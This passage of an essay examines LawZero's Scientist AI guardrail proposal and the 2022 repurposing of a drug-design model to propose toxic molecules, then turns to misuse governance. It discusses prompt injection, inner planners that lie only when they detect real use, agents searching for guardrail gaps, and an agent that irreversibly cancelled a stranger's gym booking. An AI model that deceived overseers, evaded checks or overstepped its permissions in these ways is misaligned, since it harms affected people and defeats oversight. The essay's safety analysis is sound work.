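Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm:

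- **Honest mistakes.** If no available data suggest that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal posterior will underestimate the danger.
- **Harm from a single error.** The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to harms that need many errors, or very large ones.
- **Misuse.** People can use an honest Predictor to do harm.
- **Prompt injection and other hostile inputs.** LawZero expects some resistance, because the system would record "ignore all previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote. But an attacker might corrupt the software that sorts text into facts and claims.
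- **Rigged data or starting assumptions.** Someone could choose these so that even the correct posterior leads to harm.
- **Agents built on the Predictor.** The theorem doesn't cover a Scaffold that uses the Predictor to pursue goals.
- **Several Predictors interacting.** The theorem covers only one.

The designers also have to choose which outcomes count as harmful, and they could still choose wrongly. LawZero writes that the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without being motivated to follow that principle. Bengio and colleagues say their list of harms doesn't have to be perfect, because training never optimises the Predictor against it. But an agent whose plans must pass the guardrail would have a reason to look for gaps in the list.

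### Could a planner hide inside the Predictor?

Critics of goal-free predictors worry that training might produce an inner optimiser, which would predict accurately most of the time but mislead people when it mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether harmful errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, because both would require the same rare pattern of errors.

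This reply overlooks that one planner could cause all 40 errors in the illustration. What matters is how often training produces planners, regardless of how many errors a planner would then have to make. A planner that answered everything else correctly could also have a very low loss.

The design does hinder a planner. The Predictor has no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. But it could work out the same plan again each time, and the Scaffold may show it a record of earlier questions. Training also includes questions about safety, so a planner that lied in its answers would incur a higher loss, unless it could tell training from real use and lied only in real use.

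An experiment on LawZero's *Research* page suggests one way a model might do this. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models while they processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion weights, all identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which switches off part of a network's activity at random. Some developers use dropout during training but not afterwards, so a model could treat dropout as a sign that it is being trained. The experiment doesn't show a model using this sign to deceive anyone, and developers could train the Predictor without dropout.

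Consequence-invariant training gives planners no direct advantage, so there is good reason to expect fewer of them than in systems trained by reinforcement learning. But nobody knows how many fewer, and we can't work that out from the theorem.

### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

A network may also hold information that its answers don't reveal. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of extracting that information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

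Suppose the Predictor has detected a subtle pattern in the blood tests that shows the sleeping pill is harmful, but no doctor has noticed it. When someone asks how likely it is that the pill is safe, the Predictor may instead estimate how likely a good doctor would be to say so. "The pill is safe" and "a good doctor would say the pill is safe" are either both true or both false in almost all the training data, so training may teach the Predictor to estimate the wrong one, as with the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun.

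Scientist AI writes the two statements differently, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor will learn the difference in training. A single fact about the pill can explain the company's statement, the blood tests and patients' complaints in several languages, whereas a theory about what doctors say would need a separate explanation for each. Training favours simple explanations, so it should favour the literal reading.

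That argument is good when measurements sometimes contradict the experts, but weaker on subjects such as people's motives, where nearly all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues propose testing it by asking the Predictor about both "X" and "someone says X", and by checking whether its answers stay consistent when researchers paraphrase or translate the question.

Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says the approach doesn't fully solve the problem but gives enough assurance for safety. The summary of his talk says such a system may withhold knowledge, but "it won't lie". That describes the ideal posterior, which reports only its probabilities. A trained network only approximates it, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in statements. They argue that such beliefs would be dangerous only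 if they led to a coordinated pattern of errors, so this defence also depends on such patterns being rare.

### Is a predictor useful enough?

A model that only outputs probabilities can't write a program or run an experiment, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that other parts of the system can do this while the Predictor judges what they propose. LawZero describes a generator that suggests ideas and a neutral estimator that assesses them. The Predictor can also use a search engine or run code, as long as training rewards these actions only for making the current answer more accurate.

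The Predictor's most immediate use would be as a guardrail for existing agents. Lu and Bengio write that if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor could estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. They also describe a real case in which such a check might have helped. An Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's places and removed the person at the front. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but the agent couldn't.

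It is easy to predict that cancelling a stranger's place will deprive them of it. A guardrail would have stopped the agent if the designers had listed that as a harm or written a broader rule against harming other people without their consent. It wouldn't have needed any information about the agent's motives.

Guardrails are less reliable against an agent that tries many plans. If the Predictor wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. Developers could limit the number of attempts, or shut the agent down after several rejections, but the agent might search for plans that the guardrail is likely to wrongly approve before submitting any. The theorem covers only misalignment that arises in the Predictor, so it does not bound this risk.

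### Competing with agents

Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that a non-agentic system would lose out to agents. They reply that developers can put the agency in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it. A company could then sell an agent and still use an honest Predictor. But the safety theorem excludes this kind of system.

The Predictor would have to be very capable. To judge the plans of a leading AI agent, it would need to predict their effects about as well as the agent does, or better. Bengio and colleagues expect no fundamental loss of ability compared with a language model trained on the same data with the same computing power. In principle, they say, the Predictor could reproduce what a language model does. For instance, someone could ask it for the probability that the next word of a text is "Paris", and then for the probability of every other word.

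This is a reasonable argument that the Predictor could know as much as a language model. But it also means someone could turn the Predictor back into an imitator by repeatedly asking it for the next word and adding the answer to the text. If the text continued as a character who wanted to avoid shutdown, the resulting system would have the problem that contextualisation was supposed to remove. The guardrail might block this, but anyone with a copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail.

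Cost is another obstacle. Under the proposed design, developers would have to contextualise an enormous amount of text and train a new model on it, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. A company that used the new model as a guardrail would also have to pay to run it alongside its agent.

Lu and Bengio present Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, alongside monitoring, independent checks and limits on what an agent can access. This approach is more realistic than expecting companies to stop building agents. Bengio also doesn't expect technology alone to be enough. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must be "governed through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards".

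### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would together provide up to CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), far more than LawZero started with.

LawZero's published work is still mostly theoretical. The Research page describes the design and the experiment with disturbed language models, but no tests of a Predictor. LawZero may have prototypes it hasn't described there. The July paper leaves the main practical questions to future work, including whether contextualisation works, how to approximate the posterior efficiently and how large R_shell is for particular threats.

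Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment that researchers could run before building a full Predictor. They would take an existing language model and train it further on contextualised data, with the new objective. They could then compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's, and give both models the shutdown and peer-preservation tests described above. If the retrained model behaved better, that would be the first direct evidence that the method works. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because habits learned from imitating people might have survived the retraining.

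## Misuse: a drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

The safety case for Scientist AI does not cover misuse, because people can use even an honest predictor to do harm. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company described how easily they had turned one of their everyday tools to a harmful purpose.

### Less than six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. It uses an AI system that proposes new molecules and scores how promising they are as drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers' reaction: "The thought had never previously struck us".

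To prepare the talk, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina had the system look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the system proposed 40,000 of them in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules, many of which the system predicted would be extremely toxic.

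Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins worried that just running the program might have crossed an ethical line, so they didn't narrow down the list or test anything in it. The experiment shows how quickly someone can redirect such a system, but not how many of the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. If 1 in 1,000 predictions were right, the list would contain about 40 such poisons and nearly 40,000 mistakes, and telling them apart would take much more work.

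Urbina, Ekins and their two co-authors called the experience "a wake-up call" for their field. They wanted researchers to discuss misuse openly and developers to control access to their models, but they didn't want the field to stop. Ekins said the tools "actually do have a lot of value".

### The system worked as built

The drug-discovery system had no goals in the world. It scored molecules but had no preference about whether anyone made them. It didn't deceive Urbina and Ekins or resist when they changed what it searched for, so they had complete control of it.

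The no-goals argument was right about this system, which had no reason to resist or deceive anyone. But the argument doesn't account for the user's intentions. A chemist asked to design poisons might have refused or reported the request, whereas the software produced a list of them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this is a general trade-off. A very capable AI with less agency is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it also can't decide to resist misuse. Corrigibility has a similar drawback, because anyone who can correct a system can also give it a new purpose.

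A system doesn't need goals to refuse a request. Ordinary code can block dangerous answers, as the guardrail in Scientist AI is meant to do. But people with their own copy of a system can remove the guardrail. They can often undo an agent's training to refuse, too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can undo a language model's safety training. Giving a system goals therefore doesn't reliably prevent misuse either.

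### Whoever writes the specification

Proofs have the same limitation, because whoever writes the specification decides what the system does. Checking the proof doesn't reveal whether that person means well.

Suppose a government builds a system to record everyone's movements. Its engineers specify that the system must never lose a record and that only the security service can read one. Proving that the system meets this specification would protect the records from thieves, but it would also rule out any bug that dissidents could use to delete their own. Similarly, if DNA synthesisers required a proof of safety, a government with a secret weapons programme could write an exemption for itself into the definition of "safe".

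Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, which need a regulator's digital tokens to keep running, raise the same problem. Whoever controls the tokens could shut down a dangerous AI, but also the computers of an opposition party or a newspaper. Stronger guarantees that nobody can get around the chip's rule would make this misuse harder to stop.

### Concentration of power

The more capable a system is, the more it matters who controls its specification. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an AI that is better than people at every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. They call the group whose goals it serves its "alignment target". If that group is a company's board or a few generals, the system gives no weight to what anyone else wants.

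Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. A coup takes soldiers and officials, and it may fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that reliably follow their specification could do much of that work without refusing. This would be a large-scale version of what happened at the drug company, where two people changed a capable system's purpose and it worked as directed.

The argument is weaker if the alignment target is broad enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if an AI served everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside the group. But they add that in practice developers or users could retrain the system to serve fewer people.

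They also distinguish between an AI that keeps serving the goals people had at one time and an AI that follows those goals as they change. The first is harder to misuse, because someone who seizes control can't easily redirect it. But people can't easily correct it either if the original goals turn out to be wrong.

One compromise is to require several people to agree before the specification can be changed. Suppose a change needs approval from five out of seven officials, and each has a 10% chance of going along with an attempt to seize power. If they decide independently, the attempt has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of getting five votes, compared with 1 in 10 if a single official is in charge. Engineers could prove that the software enforces the five-vote rule, but not that the officials are independent. If one person had appointed all seven, the chance might be close to 1 in 10 again. The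 rule would also let any three officials block an urgent correction.

All this is most worrying if one group has a far more powerful system than anyone else, since several groups with comparable systems might keep one another in check. But if developers release powerful models to everyone, more people can misuse them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think restricting such models to a few groups and releasing them widely both carry serious risks, and they don't claim to know which is worse.

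### How far a list is from a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thinks the experiment didn't establish that AI could readily lead to a real weapon.

Drug development gives some idea of the gap. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided drug design, explains that generating a molecule takes almost no resources compared with evaluating it. One cancer drug in the review bound extremely tightly to its target, but its developer ended the first trial early, reportedly because the drug's behaviour in the body varied too much. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty of making a poison, since a medicine also has to be safe.

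The gap may be shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), warns that AI and automated laboratories could reduce the need for human expertise, although such laboratories are still most common in advanced research.

The evidence about language models has changed too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the viability of people's plans for a biological attack. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting signs that their models could be useful for such work. Most would-be attackers still lacked the necessary laboratory skills and equipment, but models have improved greatly since then.

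The 2022 experiment is weak evidence that AI puts chemical weapons within reach of amateurs, but much better evidence that a system with no goals of its own can help someone look for poisons.

### The same tools in defence

The OPCW recommends using AI to look for dangerous chemicals that current controls miss, and to predict properties that would help inspectors detect them. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Often the same model can be used for both protection and harm. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that a model able to design antibodies against influenza could also be used to make a virus more dangerous.

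Whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers depends partly on what the defenders use it for. A new treatment has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, which could take too long to help in an attack. A better detector can be installed before an attack and guard against many threats. These defensive uses are a good argument against banning design models, but not for giving everyone unrestricted access, because defenders could still use the models under access rules.

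### Who gets to use a design model

Urbina and his colleagues suggested that developers keep sensitive models on their own computers and let outsiders send requests. A developer could then check users' credentials, limit how many molecules they can ask for and restrict what the model returns. The researchers also wanted a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, and ethics training for science students, especially those in computing. The OPCW describes similar measures, along with testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

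Such rules work better against outsiders than insiders. Urbina and Ekins would have passed any credential check, since they were experts using their own company's software. The rules also do little once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons development easy. This is a reasonable objection to rules that would shut out many honest researchers, but checking credentials takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the risk is small.

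Rules that limit who can use a model can themselves concentrate power, depending on the model. Approved laboratories would gain little power over anyone else from exclusive access to a drug-design model, but a single government might gain a great deal from exclusive access to the most capable general AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose public deliberation, in which affected groups help decide what a specification allows. This would make it harder for a small group to write the rules in its own favour. But someone still has to enforce the specification, because a group with its own AI can ignore it and write another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put more weight on measures such as mandatory outside risk assessments, clear liability and checks on customers. They expect these to reduce misuse without making an AI more likely to escape control.

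### Rules in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, governments had done more about general-purpose AI and DNA orders than about specialised design models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have so much discretion that regulators struggle to compare their results. Assessments also cover "trusted access" programmes, which give selected users access on different terms from the public, less consistently. These duties wouldn't normally apply to a model that only designs drugs, because it isn't general-purpose.

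In the United States, DNA-order screening began as a voluntary industry practice. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a shift towards executive and legislative action that both parties and industry support, although gridlock in Congress remains an obstacle. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have similar initiatives. If foreign suppliers must screen orders to sell in the American market, the practice could spread without a treaty.

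Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) find in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that no existing mechanism ties safeguards for specialised biological models to particular advances. They propose "if-then" rules, under which policymakers decide in advance which capabilities would be hazardous and how to respond if a model acquires one. This partly answers the worry about premature regulation, because the strictest measures would not apply until there was evidence of a hazardous capability. But the rules depend on someone testing the models often enough to detect one.

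Safeguards on chemical design models were also mostly voluntary. The experts advising the OPCW found that safeguards vary widely between suppliers. They recommended that the organisation keep a list of suppliers, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and encourage companies to manage the risks.

Because some misuse will get past these controls, other proposals focus on limiting the damage. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, warn that capabilities once confined to state programmes are increasingly available to others. Their plan covers preventing attacks, detecting them, identifying who was responsible and recovering afterwards. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also lists outbreak surveillance alongside controls on models and DNA orders.

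GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to lead more people to attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and researchers in poorly funded laboratories without proper safety procedures. Background checks would do little to prevent their accidents, because most of these people mean no harm.
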